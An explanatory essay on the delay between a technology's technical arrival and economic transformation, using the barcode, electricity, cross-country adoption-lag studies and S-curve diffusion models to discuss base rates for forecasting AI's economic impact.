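# Technical arrival and economic transformation: the lag between them and what it does to base rates for AI

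## What separates a working technology from a transformed economy?

Technical arrival is the point at which a technology does its job reliably enough for ordinary buyers to use it. Economic transformation is a large, lasting change in how an economy produces. Decades can pass between the two. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) places the resulting surge in American manufacturing productivity after 1919.

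Economic historians study this lag to explain why growth speeds up and slows down. It also matters to forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI), who can estimate the chance that AI will transform an economy by counting how many earlier technologies of similar promise did so. That count depends on how they treat technologies that work and sell but have yet to change the economy much.

### The stages, and the barcode as an example

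At least seven stages lie between an idea and a changed economy. The barcode illustrates them well because the economists Basker and Simcoe, in *how barcode changed retailing*, used US Census records of the firms that registered for one to trace its spread. The table dates technical arrival to 1974, the year of the first scanner in a shop.

| Stage | What it means | The barcode |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Somebody shows that a method can work | US patent, 1952 |
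| Usable product | Ordinary buyers can get a reliable version | First scanner, in an Ohio supermarket, 1974 |
| First adoption | A few firms or industries take it up | Food and drug industries, later 1970s |
| Wide adoption | Large numbers of possible users have it | Makers of clothing, furniture and electronics, 1980s |
| Intensive use | Users run much of their work through it | Stock control and wider product ranges, from the 1980s |
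| Measured productivity gain | Output rises relative to inputs in the statistics | Retail, 1990s and early 2000s |
| Reorganised economy | Firms, jobs and supply chains take another shape | Growth of the large retail chains, 1990s and early 2000s |

The stages overlap, and the last two arrived more or less together. A standoff delayed the barcode in its first decade. Scanners and printed codes are useless without each other, so shops and manufacturers each preferred the other to spend first. Large food retailers, wholesalers and manufacturers broke the standoff by agreeing on the standard among themselves, and by the end of the 1970s firms with a barcode registration accounted for 60% of employment in the American food and drug industries. Elsewhere, big general retailers pushed suppliers to adopt it. Kmart began to require barcoded packages in 1983 and Walmart in 1987.

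Adoption also benefited individual firms long before it benefited the economy. Basker and Simcoe compared registered manufacturers with unregistered ones of the same size and earlier growth. Employment at the registered firms rose by about 10% in the year after registration and stayed there. But total manufacturing employment barely changed in those years, most likely because registered firms won orders that the big retailers would otherwise have placed with someone else. A forecaster who looked only at adopters in 1985 would have seen a large effect without seeing that most of it was taken from their competitors.

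The productivity gains in retail came some twenty years after the first scan. In the meantime, shops and suppliers made complementary investments, the redesign, training, software and infrastructure that a technology needs before it raises productivity. It is hard to say how much of the gain came from the barcode, since retailers bought scanners, inventory systems and warehouses as one package. The length of the lag also depends on the starting point, since the 1990s came about twenty years after the first shop scanner but about forty after the patent. Economists who compare countries generally measure the adoption lag, which runs from a technology's invention until it comes into use in a given country. This measure leaves out everything in the lower half of the table.

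A technology can be widely adopted without being used intensively. A survey would record a shop that scans goods at the till as an adopter of the barcode, but if the shop still counts its shelves by hand, its intensity of use (how much an adopter uses the technology) is low. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Narayanan assigns a different measure to each stage between technical capability and economic change. Benchmarks, which are standard tests, measure what a method can do. Uplift studies compare people working with and without a product to measure whether it helps. Surveys track early adoption, and only economic indicators show the final adaptation of firms and institutions. Good results on one measure are weak evidence about the next. For example, he points out that an AI system can pass the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions.

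### Productivity, and technologies with many uses

Productivity is output per unit of input. The usual measure is labour productivity, which the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) gives as gross domestic product per hour worked. It can rise simply because each worker has more equipment, which economists call capital deepening. Total factor productivity compares output with labour and capital combined. Its growth is the output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of extra hours and extra capital. RAND, the American research institute, describes this remainder as the best available proxy for technological progress itself, though it also includes better management, measurement errors and anything else not counted separately.

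Suppose a shop handles 20,000 items a week with 1,000 hours of work, or 20 items an hour. It installs scanners and a stock system, which raises the value of its equipment by 30%, and now handles 24,000 items in the same hours. Labour productivity has risen by 20%. For total factor productivity, a common method weights capital by one third and labour by two thirds, roughly their shares of income:

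total factor productivity = output ÷ (capital^⅓ × labour^⅔)

Output has risen by a factor of 1.20 and combined inputs by 1.30^⅓, or about 1.09, so output per unit of combined input has risen by about 10%. About half of the increase in output per hour came from having more equipment and half from using all the inputs better.

If every shop in the country did the same over ten years, and shops made up a tenth of the economy, national labour productivity would end up 2% higher. That would add 0.2 percentage points to growth in each of the ten years, which is hard to pick out when Basker and Simcoe put average American labour productivity growth at 1.3% a year between 2004 and their study of 2017. Once the last shop had its scanners, growth would drop back to its earlier rate, though productivity would stay at the higher level.

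A technology that raises growth for longer has to reach more sectors and go on getting better. Economists call this a general-purpose technology, after a 1995 article by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who gave it three features:

- many sectors use it;
- it keeps improving after its introduction;
- it makes invention in the sectors that use it more productive, a feature they named innovational complementarity.

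Accounts of long lags rely mostly on the third feature. Electric motors cut factories' energy bills, but David and Wright quote Bresnahan and Trajtenberg as saying that the larger benefit came from the better factory designs that flexible power allowed. People had to invent those designs and then build them. The barcode has only some of the features. It reached all of retail and helped make automated stock control possible, but the printed code itself changed little.

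The category's boundaries are unclear. Richard Lipsey, Clifford Bekar and Kenneth Carlaw used four similar criteria and produced a list that included the waterwheel, the railway, lasers, the internet and flexible manufacturing. Nathan Rosenberg proposed adding chemical engineering. David and Wright doubted that history had been long enough for so many separate revolutions, and suggested that some items on such lists were branches of deeper breakthroughs. This makes cases hard to count, since mass production and electrification, for example, might be one success or two.

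### How much change counts as transformation

People apply "transformative" to anything from a better spreadsheet to the Industrial Revolution. Holden Karnofsky, who strongly influenced how the term is used in AI, defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone objected that nobody had made clear what "comparable" meant, and proposed three levels of transformative AI instead.

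All their levels involve practically irreversible change, which no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources. A narrowly transformative technology brings such change to one domain, as nuclear weapons did to warfare. A transformative technology changes most important aspects of life, and a key sign is a pervasive rise in economic productivity. Their historical examples are electricity and the internal combustion engine. Radically transformative change, the top level, must also be extreme enough to shift long-run measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. They found no clear evidence that any single technology had done this alone.

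Economists have tended to define economic transformation by a numerical threshold. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, list among other proposals real output growth of at least 30% a year, about ten times the average of the industrial age. At that rate an economy doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. A lower threshold, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) attributes to the same three economists, is total factor productivity growth of at least three to five times the historical rate.

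Electricity meets the first scheme's standard but not the second's. It is a model case for Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle level because it reached almost everything people do, and removing it now would kill many people. Its effect looks smaller in growth statistics. David and Wright use estimates that total factor productivity in the American private economy rose about 22% in the 1920s, electricity's best decade, or 2% a year. That would be three times the earlier rate only if the earlier rate had been below 0.7%. They also attribute part of the increase to changes in the labour market after mass immigration from Europe ended, so electricity's own share was smaller. Neither electricity nor steam comes close to the bar of 30% output growth, because the growth they produced is what makes up the industrial-age average.

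The choice of what to measure matters as much as the height of the threshold. In manufacturing, total factor productivity grew by 76% over the same decade, above 5% a year, after some three decades below 1%. American manufacturing would therefore meet a threshold of three to five times the earlier growth rate, while the American economy as a whole quite possibly would not. A usable threshold has to specify the measure, the size of the change, the territory or sector, and how long the change must last. Brynjolfsson and colleagues doubt that any single indicator has a sharp boundary and would rather watch several. That is sensible for monitoring an economy, but counting past transformations requires a yes or no for each case.

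Some definitions require no change in the economy. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) calls AI transformative when it lets machines do every economically valuable task better than humans and thereby, "if implemented", fully automate human labour. The condition "if implemented" covers every stage after the usable product. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone likewise define their levels by a technology's potential for change, because nobody can be certain of its effects in advance. A system could meet either definition before any firm had changed its operations. There are good reasons to define the term this way, but a forecaster who used the capability definition for AI and the growth definition for electricity would be comparing the arrival of one technology with the economic effects of the other.

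### Reference classes, base rates and three bins

A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster compares with a new one. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. If 6 of 20 comparable technologies transformed an economy, the base rate is 30%. A forecaster would start by giving the twenty-first a 30% chance, then adjust that estimate after learning more about it.

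General-purpose technologies are a seriously flawed reference class for estimating base rates for AI, though they look like the natural one. Lipsey and his co-authors' later definition, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone adopt, requires that the technology "eventually comes to be widely used" and has many spillovers. A technology can meet that condition only after it has succeeded, so the class excludes failures and the base rate comes out close to 100%. A fairer class uses only what people could see at the time. It consists of heralded technologies, meaning those that reached ordinary buyers and that informed contemporaries expected to have large economic effects. These fall into three bins.

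The first bin holds technologies that transformed an economy. Electricity belongs there if the threshold is Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle level and arrival means the central power stations of the early 1880s. The second bin holds abandoned technologies, such as supersonic passenger flight, which arrived in 1976, when Concorde began carrying paying passengers, and ended in 2003, when its two airlines withdrew it. The third holds unresolved cases, which remain in use but have not transformed an economy. 3D printing belongs there if arrival means the first commercial machines of the late 1980s. Engineers rely on it for prototypes and some finished parts, but most manufacturing does not use it.

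If every technology had either transformed an economy or failed, calculating the base rate would be simple division. But suppose that of 20 heralded technologies, 6 transformed an economy, 6 failed and were abandoned by their users, and 8 are unresolved. Counting the unresolved cases as failures gives a base rate of 6 out of 20, or 30%. Counting them as eventual successes gives 14 out of 20, or 70%. Leaving them out gives 6 out of 12, or 50%, but this assumes that they will eventually divide in the same proportion as the resolved cases, which there is little reason to expect. Slow successes stay unresolved longer than quick ones, and so do technologies that have settled permanently into a profitable niche.

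The count also depends on when it is made. In 1984, ten years after its arrival, the barcode would have been unresolved even under a threshold that required only a transformed retail sector. By the early 2000s, it could reasonably have been placed in the first bin. Methods that account for each technology's age can narrow the range between 30% and 70%, because ten years without a transformation are weaker evidence against a later one than sixty years are.

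They cannot correct for a badly chosen threshold. If transformation means 30% growth a year, even electricity goes into the third bin, because it is still in use but has not met the threshold some 140 years after the first central power stations. It would be odd to call that a delay.

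## How long do countries take to adopt a new technology?

On average, a technology reaches a country about four decades after its invention. Three studies give roughly that figure, though they use much the same method and overlapping data. Averages for single technologies range from 2 years for fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks to almost 120 for steam and motor ships. Newer technologies have generally arrived sooner after invention than older ones, but part of the apparent acceleration comes from how researchers choose technologies and decide when each one began.

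### Inferring an adoption date from a curve

Few countries recorded who first used a telephone or a lorry, but many counted their telephones or measured how much freight their railways carried. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) used such totals to estimate adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They relied on a common pattern in the totals, in which use grows fast at first and then more slowly. If growth is still slowing sharply in one country but became steady long ago in another, the first country probably started using the technology later. The familiar S-shaped, or logistic, curve was little help because it tracks the share of possible users who have adopted a technology, and few countries surveyed that.

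Their model offers a reason for the slowdown. A technology consists of a series of versions, and a country takes up each version some years after it appears. Early on, every added version greatly widens what the technology can do, but the hundredth adds little to the ninety-nine before it. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps mean equal percentage changes, use climbs steeply and then bends towards a straight line. In words, the equation is:

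log of use = the country's own level + log of national income + a common trend + the effect of years since adoption − the effect of labour costs + error

A draft of the article, Comin and Hobijn (2008), gives it in symbols:

m = β₁ + y + β₂t + β₃[(μ − 1) ln(t − T) − (1 − α)(y − l)] + ε

- m is the log of the amount of the technology in use in year t, or of the output people make with it;
- β₁ is a constant for each country and technology, and reflects how heavily the country uses the technology;
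- y is the log of gross domestic product, and y − l the log of gross domestic product per head, which stands in for wages;
- β₂t is a steady trend, which covers such things as a falling price;
- T is the year of adoption, so ln(t − T) is the log of the years since then;
- ε is the error.

The adoption lag is T minus the year of invention. Comin and Hobijn set μ at 1.3 and α at 0.3, based on American data on price markups and labour's share of income. They estimated β₂ and β₃ from the United States, whose records they trusted most, and used the same values for every other country, so they had to estimate only β₁ and T for each of those.

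To see how the equation estimates the adoption date T, suppose that β₃(μ − 1) equals 1. Apart from the effects of income and the common trend, use then grows by 1/(t − T) a year, which is 10% in the tenth year after adoption, 5% in the twentieth and 2% in the fiftieth. Now suppose two countries have the same number of cars in 1950, but this remaining growth is 10% in one and 2% in the other. The equation dates adoption to about 1940 in the first and 1900 in the second. If the car was invented in 1885, the lags are 55 and 15 years. The number of cars doesn't affect these dates, because β₁ absorbs it.

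For steam and motor ships, the draft measures the tonnage of each country's merchant fleet and counts each lag from 1788, the year of the first American steamboat patent. The estimated adoption years are 1813 for the United States (a lag of 25 years), 1868 for Argentina (80 years), 1901 for Japan (113 years) and 1959 for Nigeria (171 years). These dates come from a fitted curve and need not match any event. Japan's big steamship company, Nippon Yusen, dates from 1885, sixteen years before the country's estimated adoption year. The equation also fits the Japanese data badly because it cannot represent the loss of nearly the whole fleet in the Second World War.

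For almost a third of the 1,278 pairs of country and technology with enough data, the curve gave an adoption year more than ten years before the technology was invented. Some records were too noisy, and others began long after the curve had bent. In some African countries, decolonisation or civil war made the curve bend the wrong way. Comin and Hobijn discarded these estimates along with a few imprecise ones, and kept about two thirds.

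Comin and Hobijn's published mean adoption lag is 45 years. In their draft, the mean was 47 years and the median was 35, so some very long lags pull the average up. They also calculated that differences in adoption lags could account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per head between countries.

### Arrival and intensity of use

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found a mean lag of 42 years. They also used the country constant, β₁, which the earlier study had set aside. A late start moves a country's curve to the right, while low intensity of use moves it down, so the country has less of the technology than its income would suggest, even long after adoption.

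Poorer countries were catching up with the West in how soon they got new technologies but falling behind in how much they used them. For each year later that a technology was invented, its adoption lag was 0.76% shorter in the West (seventeen rich countries, including Japan) and 1.06% shorter elsewhere. On the fitted trend, non-Western countries used a technology invented in 1820 at about 55% of Western intensity and one invented in 1970 at about 26%.

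Comin and Mestieri put the average intensity outside the West at 47% of the Western level, but that average appears to include the Western countries themselves, which are at 100% by definition. Without them, the average is about 36%.

Average income in the West was 1.9 times the non-Western average in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri estimated trends in how late technologies reached countries and how intensively they were used there. When they put these trends into a model of growth, it reproduced about three quarters of the increase in the income gap. Late arrival mattered most in the nineteenth century and low intensity of use in the twentieth. The result depends on the model, but it is a good reason not to treat a technology's arrival in a country as a sign that the country's economy is about to change.

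The method assumes that the curve bends in the same way in every country. To test this, Comin and Mestieri let the bend differ between countries and could not reject the common shape in 94% of cases. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because tests on short or noisy series can rarely reject anything.

### Thirty-one technologies

The newest estimates come from *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), Working Paper 91 of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. The paper covers 31 technologies and 139 countries, adding three generations of mobile network (2G, 3G and 4G), solar power, wind power and electric cars to the older data. The mean lag is 41 years and the median 36. All three studies draw on the same historical database, so their close agreement is not independent confirmation.

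| Technology | Start date | What the data count | Countries with usable estimates | Mean lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | Invention, 1779 | Spindles | 25 | 117 |
| Electricity | First commercial power station in New York, 1882 | Electricity generated | 73 | 49 |
| Cars | Daimler's first petrol vehicle, 1885 | Cars in use | 60 | 39 |
| Solar power | Silicon cell at Bell Labs, 1954 | Electricity generated | 35 | 56 |
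| Electric cars | General Motors prototype, 1973 | Electric cars in use | 21 | 37 |
| Personal computers | First computer with a microprocessor, 1973 | Computers | 63 | 14 |
| Internet | Introduction of its common protocol, 1983 | People with access | 43 | 6 |
| 4G | Commercial launch in Norway, 2009 | People within range of a network | 32 | 2 |

A forecaster can learn more about how long adoption will take from knowing the technology than from knowing the country. In the working paper's table of variances, differences between technologies account for 44% of the variation in lags and differences between countries for 14%. Another 14% belongs to the two jointly, because the data cover different technologies in different countries, and neither explains the remaining 28%. (The paper's text gives the joint share as 28%, which is the table's figure for the unexplained part.)

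Only 57% of the 2,233 pairs of country and technology gave usable estimates, and the share varied widely by technology. Fink and colleagues could use 63 of 64 countries for personal computers but only 23 of 110 for 2G. Their 2G records begin in 2000, nine years after the first commercial network. By then many countries had probably built most of their coverage, so their adoption curves had little bend left to measure. The 23 usable countries may well be the later adopters, which would make the average of 8 years too long.

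The rule for excluding implausible dates is also loose for recent technologies. It allows an adoption year up to ten years before invention, which is a small margin for steamships but a very large one for 4G. About a tenth of the countries in the 4G average have adoption dates earlier than the first 4G launch anywhere.

For the newest technologies, the estimated adoption dates are suspiciously close to the start of the records. For electric cars, adding the mean lag of 37 years to the start date of 1973 gives 2010, the year the data begin, and the lag hardly varies between countries. The same sum gives 1999 for 2G, 2008 for 3G and 2011 for 4G, whose records begin in 2000, 2007 and 2012. The equation tends to produce this result because ln(t − T) requires an adoption year earlier than the country's first observation, and a short series provides little else to fix the date. The figures of 37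 years and 2 years are therefore best read as rough indications of when record-keeping began.

### Are adoption lags getting shorter?

WIPO describes a move from adoption lags to "real-time diffusion", in which people almost anywhere can get an innovation almost at once. In the foreword to its *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, it contrasts the telegraph, which took decades to spread, with ChatGPT's first month. But ChatGPT's users already had computers, phones and connections, whereas a country that wanted the telegraph had to put up wires.

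There is solid evidence of a long decline in adoption lags. In their 2008 draft, Comin and Hobijn found that the lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later a technology was invented. Fink and colleagues' table shows a similar decline. Weighted by the number of countries, the mean lag is 78 years for technologies dated 1779 to 1855, 45 years for those dated 1876 to 1924, and 17 years for those from 1950 onwards. The fall from 78 to 45 years is the most reliable part of the trend, because the technologies in the first two groups are old enough for most slow countries to appear in the data.

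It is less clear when the decline was fastest. The 2008 draft found almost the same slope before and after 1950, and concluded that the acceleration began long before digital technology. An earlier study by Comin and Hobijn, using different methods, found that diffusion sped up markedly after the Second World War. They attributed this to countries becoming more alike in education, government, openness to trade and the technologies they already had.

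The abstract of the WIPO working paper reports a more dramatic fall in lags, from 50 years before 1950 to 15 years "post-2000". Only two of the 31 technologies date from after 2000, so any figure for this century rests on two generations of the same product, 3G and 4G. Their lags were 7 and 2 years, an average of about 5. The figure of 15 is much closer to the average for everything since 1950.

Recent technologies that spread slowly are also missing from the data. Suppose that half of all technologies take 5 years to reach a country and half take 50, whatever the year they were launched. In data that end in 2023, the average lag would be 27.5 years for technologies launched in 1900 but only 5 years for those launched in 2010, because the slow half would not have arrived yet. Lags would seem to have fallen by more than 80%, though the true average had stayed the same. The same data can show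 a lag of at most about 14 years for a technology launched in 2009, but more than two centuries for the steamship.

The timing of historical events may explain part of the older decline in a similar way. Many countries took up a backlog of technologies soon after they industrialised, opened to trade or gained independence. Nigeria's estimated date for steam and motor ships is 1959, a year before its independence. If a country adopted everything in 1960, its lag would be 172 years for the steamship, 75 for the car and 10 for the oxygen furnace used in steelmaking, which was invented in 1950. The decline would then reflect the country's history rather than how quickly technologies could spread. Japan partly fits this pattern. Comin and Hobijn estimated a long lag there for steamships, which it could hardly adopt on any scale before the political restoration of 1867, but its lags for twentieth-century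 inventions were about as short as America's.

This explanation applies less to rich countries, and their lags have fallen more slowly. Fink and colleagues found that lags fell by 0.68% for each later year of invention in advanced economies, against 1.22% in developing ones. At those rates, lags halve in about a century in advanced economies and in under sixty years in developing ones. Neither trend is safe to extend, because the two fitted lines cross at around 1980 and after that imply that developing countries adopt new technologies sooner than the rich countries that mostly invented them.

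#### Different clocks for different technologies

The start dates mark different kinds of events, which makes some lags longer and others shorter. For 2G, 3G and 4G, Fink and colleagues measured from the first sale to the public, when engineers had already developed the product and it was at or near technical arrival. For solar power, they measured from a 1954 laboratory cell, decades before anyone could buy solar electricity at an ordinary price. For the electric car, they measured from a prototype that General Motors displayed at a symposium.

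The lag for electric cars depends heavily on the start date. The average lag would be roughly zero if counted from December 2010, when Nissan began selling the Leaf, one of the first modern electric cars for the mass market. The lag would be well over a century if counted from the 1890s, when Americans could already buy electric cars. Both dates are defensible answers to different questions, but only the Leaf's launch comes close to technical arrival as ordinary buyers of the current technology would recognise it.

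Start dates explain only part of the slow progress of energy technologies. Fink and colleagues date the personal computer, the handheld mobile phone and the electric car to early working models from 1973. The first two have a mean lag of 14 years, and the electric car has one of 37. The electric-car records start late, but very few people in any country drove one before 2010, when personal computers had been common for two decades. Solar power, wind power and electric cars together have a mean lag of 39 years, the same as the petrol car of 1885, compared with a mean of 11 for the other technologies since 1950. Fink and colleagues suggest infrastructure, ease of scaling up and policy support as reasons for the difference. All three energy technologies also had to compete with existing ones, such as coal plants and petrol engines.

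So the average since 1950 depends heavily on which technologies are in the sample. A sample with more energy technologies and fewer generations of mobile network would show a much slower decline.

#### Coverage is not use

In the working paper, Fink and colleagues also found that developing countries have caught up in how intensively they use newer technologies. For technologies invented before 1990, they confirmed the divergence in intensity that Comin and Mestieri had found. For those invented after 1990, the divergence reversed, with intensity in developing countries at 110% of the advanced-country level for 2G, 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G.

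But these three are the only post-1990 technologies in the data, and the researchers measured them by the number of people living within range of a signal. Somebody who lives near a mast and has no phone counts the same as somebody who works online all day. Once a rich country's network reaches everyone, its measure can rise no further, and poorer countries catch up as they build more masts. In the older mobile-phone series, which counts users, average intensity is only 43% of the advanced level. Some of this contrast may come from the different periods, since poorer countries gained many phone users after the early 2000s. The coverage figures show that signals spread quickly, but not that people in poorer countries now use new technologies as intensively as people in rich ones.

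The working paper reports that, for technologies after 1990, adoption lags fall by 5.7% with each later year of invention. This estimate comes from the same three series and uses 12 observations for advanced economies. That is too little data to support a claim about technology in general, but it is fair evidence that a new generation of an established network can reach most countries within a decade.

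### Successes only, and only their arrival

All of these samples consist of technologies that spread, so a mean of 41 years describes only how long successful technologies took. The historical database covers 104 technologies, from which Comin and Mestieri took the 25 with good data in both rich and poor countries. They then assumed that these 25 were representative of everything invented in the period. This seems unlikely, because a technology that failed to spread beyond a few countries could not have met the data condition. Fink and colleagues selected their technologies on the same principle, so neither sample could have included supersonic airliners, for example.

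Even for the successes, the lag covers only the time until a technology arrives. Electricity's mean lag of 49 years puts its arrival in the average country at about 1931, when the fitted curve begins there, but most households may have waited much longer for a connection. The lag also excludes the further wait for higher productivity that David and Wright found in American factories.

In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) measured a longer period, from invention to widespread commercial use, for 13 innovations. These included consumer products such as the car, the video recorder and the cash machine for comparison. The period ranged from 20 to almost 70 years. The researchers were surprised by how long the car took, which they linked partly to incomes and economic growth. The UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC) summarises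 the review's finding for energy technologies as typically three to four decades from early research to significant commercial deployment.

These figures measure something different from the cross-country averages, although they look similar. Gross and colleagues followed each innovation to widespread use, whereas the economists dated a technology's first real uptake in every country, including the last to adopt it. Like the other studies, the energy study is weakened by covering only innovations that succeeded, 13 in all.

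Much of the disagreement about how fast energy technologies spread comes from different definitions of adoption. Rogan, in *How long does energy innovation take?*, describes full commercialisation as a fifth of total market capacity. The International Energy Agency used a far lower threshold, 1% of the market in whichever country moves first, and estimated that climate technologies would need between 18 and more than 100 years to reach it from a first prototype, according to Axios' *The long road to clean energy innovation* (2020). At the other extreme, an analysis by Wilson and Grubler, cited by Gross and colleagues, found that whole clusters of energy technologies took 80 to 130 years to dominate the world market.

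The energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool has cited nuclear power in France and improved cooking stoves in rural China as evidence that energy transitions need not take generations. Grubler and his co-authors replied that such cases generally involve a direct substitute for something older, a technology already proven in another market, or an obvious benefit to the buyer. They argued that change is slower when it requires several new technologies at once, along with new infrastructure and institutions. Electric cars, for example, need a charging network.

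## Can an early adoption curve show where it will end?

An early adoption curve usually can't show where it will end. The share of people or firms using a new technology tends to follow an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears a ceiling. At first, a product that will end up with a fifth of its market grows almost exactly like one that will end up with nine tenths. The difference becomes obvious only once growth slows, when a forecast is much less useful.

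The cross-country studies used the bend in an adoption curve to work out when the technology had arrived. Predicting where a curve will end from its early years is harder, because the curve has hardly bent by then.

### The spread of hybrid corn

The S-curve became a standard tool of economics through the work of Zvi Griliches on hybrid corn, which is maize grown from seed that breeders produce by crossing inbred plants. Farmers in Iowa planted hybrids on 6% of their corn acreage in 1935 and on 90% in 1940, while farmers in Georgia barely used them until the late 1940s. To compare such histories, Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted the same curve, the logistic, to 31 states:

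P = K ÷ (1 + e^−(a + bt))

- P is the share of corn acreage planted with hybrids in year t;
- K is the ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off;
- b is the speed;
- a places the curve earlier or later in time.

The midpoint is the year in which P reaches half the ceiling, at t = −a/b. The curve is steepest there and symmetrical around that point, but percentage growth is fastest at the beginning. The continuously compounded growth rate is b × (1 − P/K) a year, which is close to b when P is small, half of b at the midpoint, and almost zero near the ceiling.

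The speed, b, alone determines how long adoption takes to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. Rearranging the formula shows that the ratio P ÷ (K − P), the adoption achieved over the adoption still to come, grows by a constant percentage each year. This ratio is 1/9 at 10% of the ceiling and 9 at 90%, so it has to rise 81-fold. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, so the rise takes 4.39 ÷ b years.

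| State | Year at 10% of the ceiling | Speed (b) | Ceiling (K) | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 100% | 4.3 |
| Kansas | 1940 | 0.45 | 94% | 9.8 |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 53% | 9.8 |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 80% | 8.8 |

The date of hybrid corn's technical arrival varied by region because breeders had to develop seed for each climate. If arrival means the first year hybrids clearly outyielded older varieties in local tests, it came on average about two years before the dates in the table. Good hybrids existed in the Corn Belt of the Midwest by the early 1930s but not in the South until the mid-1940s, so much of the South's apparent slowness came from farmers waiting for usable seed. Seed companies went first to places where farmers grew a lot of corn close together, because selling there was cheaper.

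Griliches estimated each ceiling, K, by eye, plotting the data on special graph paper and trying different values until the points formed a straight line. He then fitted the curve only to points between 5% and 95% of that ceiling, because small errors in the data have a large effect at the extremes. This worked well as a summary of a mostly complete process, which is how he described it. But a forecaster in the first years of a technology has only points below the 5% cutoff, which Griliches excluded.

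### Why adoption follows an S

Griliches used the logistic curve mainly because it fitted the data and was easy to work with. In *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, David (2003) notes that the hybrid corn article neither justified the curve theoretically nor explained why farmers did not all switch at once. Researchers have since proposed two competing kinds of explanation.

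The economist Edwin Mansfield proposed in 1961 that information about a technology spreads like an infection. People who have adopted it meet people who have not, and some of the second group are persuaded:

change in P per year = n × P × (1 − P)

P is the share of potential users who have adopted, and n reflects how often a meeting leads to adoption. Growth is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, and slow at the end because there are few people left to persuade. Adoption therefore follows a logistic curve with speed n and a ceiling of 100% of potential users.

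Frank Bass, who studied marketing, extended the idea in 1969 to include people who adopt without any influence from earlier users, for example after seeing an advertisement. His equation replaces n × P with p + qP, where p is the influence of outside information and q that of existing users. If p is zero, it becomes Mansfield's equation.

The main alternative starts from differences between adopters. Geroski (2000), in *Models of technology diffusion*, calls models of this kind probit models, after a statistical method for analysing yes-or-no choices. Suppose that a harvesting machine costs a farmer $1,000 a year and saves $10 an acre. It pays on farms of more than 100 acres, or more than 50 if the price halves. Few farms are very large, many are medium-sized and few are tiny, so a steadily falling price can produce an S-curve even if every farmer knows all about the machine from the start.

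The shape of the curve does little to show which of these explanations is right. If differences between adopters follow a bell curve, adoption follows an S-shaped curve called the cumulative normal. Griliches considered using it and found it almost the same as the logistic over the usual range of data.

Price changes separate the two explanations better. In the basic contagion model, adoption keeps rising at a constant price because news keeps spreading. A price cut may speed adoption by persuading more of the people who hear about the technology, but it doesn't raise the ceiling. In a probit model, adoption stops if the price, the technology and the users' circumstances all stay the same, because everyone who would gain from buying has already bought. A price cut then brings in a new group of buyers at once and raises the ceiling. So under contagion, a flat stretch in the curve suggests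 that few potential adopters remain, but under a probit model it may only mean that the price has stopped falling.

Hybrid corn shows signs of both. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, wrote that farmers doubted the new seed and took time to be convinced, which fits an explanation based on information. But adoption was also faster where the seed paid better. Hybrids yielded roughly 15 to 20% more than older varieties almost everywhere, which meant an extra 7.5 to 10 bushels an acre on land that had yielded 50, but only 3 to 4 on land that had yielded 20. Griliches suggested that a larger gain is both a stronger incentive and easier to notice amid normal variation in harvests. Mansfield similarly found that, for industrial equipment such as diesel locomotives, profitability and the size of the initial investment could explain most of the differences in adoption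 speed between innovations.

David preferred to explain delays without assuming that buyers were ignorant, and he criticised both Griliches and Mansfield for neglecting fixed costs. In his models, well-informed buyers wait because adoption is not yet profitable at their scale. This approach is more useful for predicting a ceiling because it involves asking who would gain from the technology and at what price.

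### Two products that start alike

Suppose two products each start with 2% of their potential users and spread at a speed of 0.5 a year. One is a niche product with a ceiling of 20%, and the other has a ceiling of 90%. The last column of the table adds a slightly faster niche product, with a speed of 0.58.

| Year | Ceiling 20%, speed 0.5 | Ceiling 90%, speed 0.5 | Ceiling 20%, speed 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
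| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 3.1% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 4 | 9.0% | 12.9% | 10.6% |
| 8 | 17% | 50% | 18% |
| 12 | 20% | 81% | 20% |

At year 2, the first two products are 0.6 percentage points apart. A random survey of 1,000 firms would have a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way, so it could easily rank them in the wrong order. By year 8, one product has reached 17% of its market and the other 50%.

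Larger surveys would help less than one might expect, because the forecaster has to estimate both the speed of adoption and its ceiling. For the first two years, adoption of the faster niche product stays within a tenth of a percentage point of adoption of the nearly universal one. Early growth of about 60% a year fits a slightly faster product with a low ceiling and a slightly slower one with a high ceiling equally well.

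The ceiling becomes easier to estimate after the midpoint, when the yearly gains begin to shrink. On a logistic curve, the ceiling is twice the level at which the gains were largest. The slower niche product passes its midpoint after 4.4 years, and the nearly universal one after 7.6. But a forecaster could mistake a recession or a pause in price cuts for the midpoint and set the ceiling far too low.

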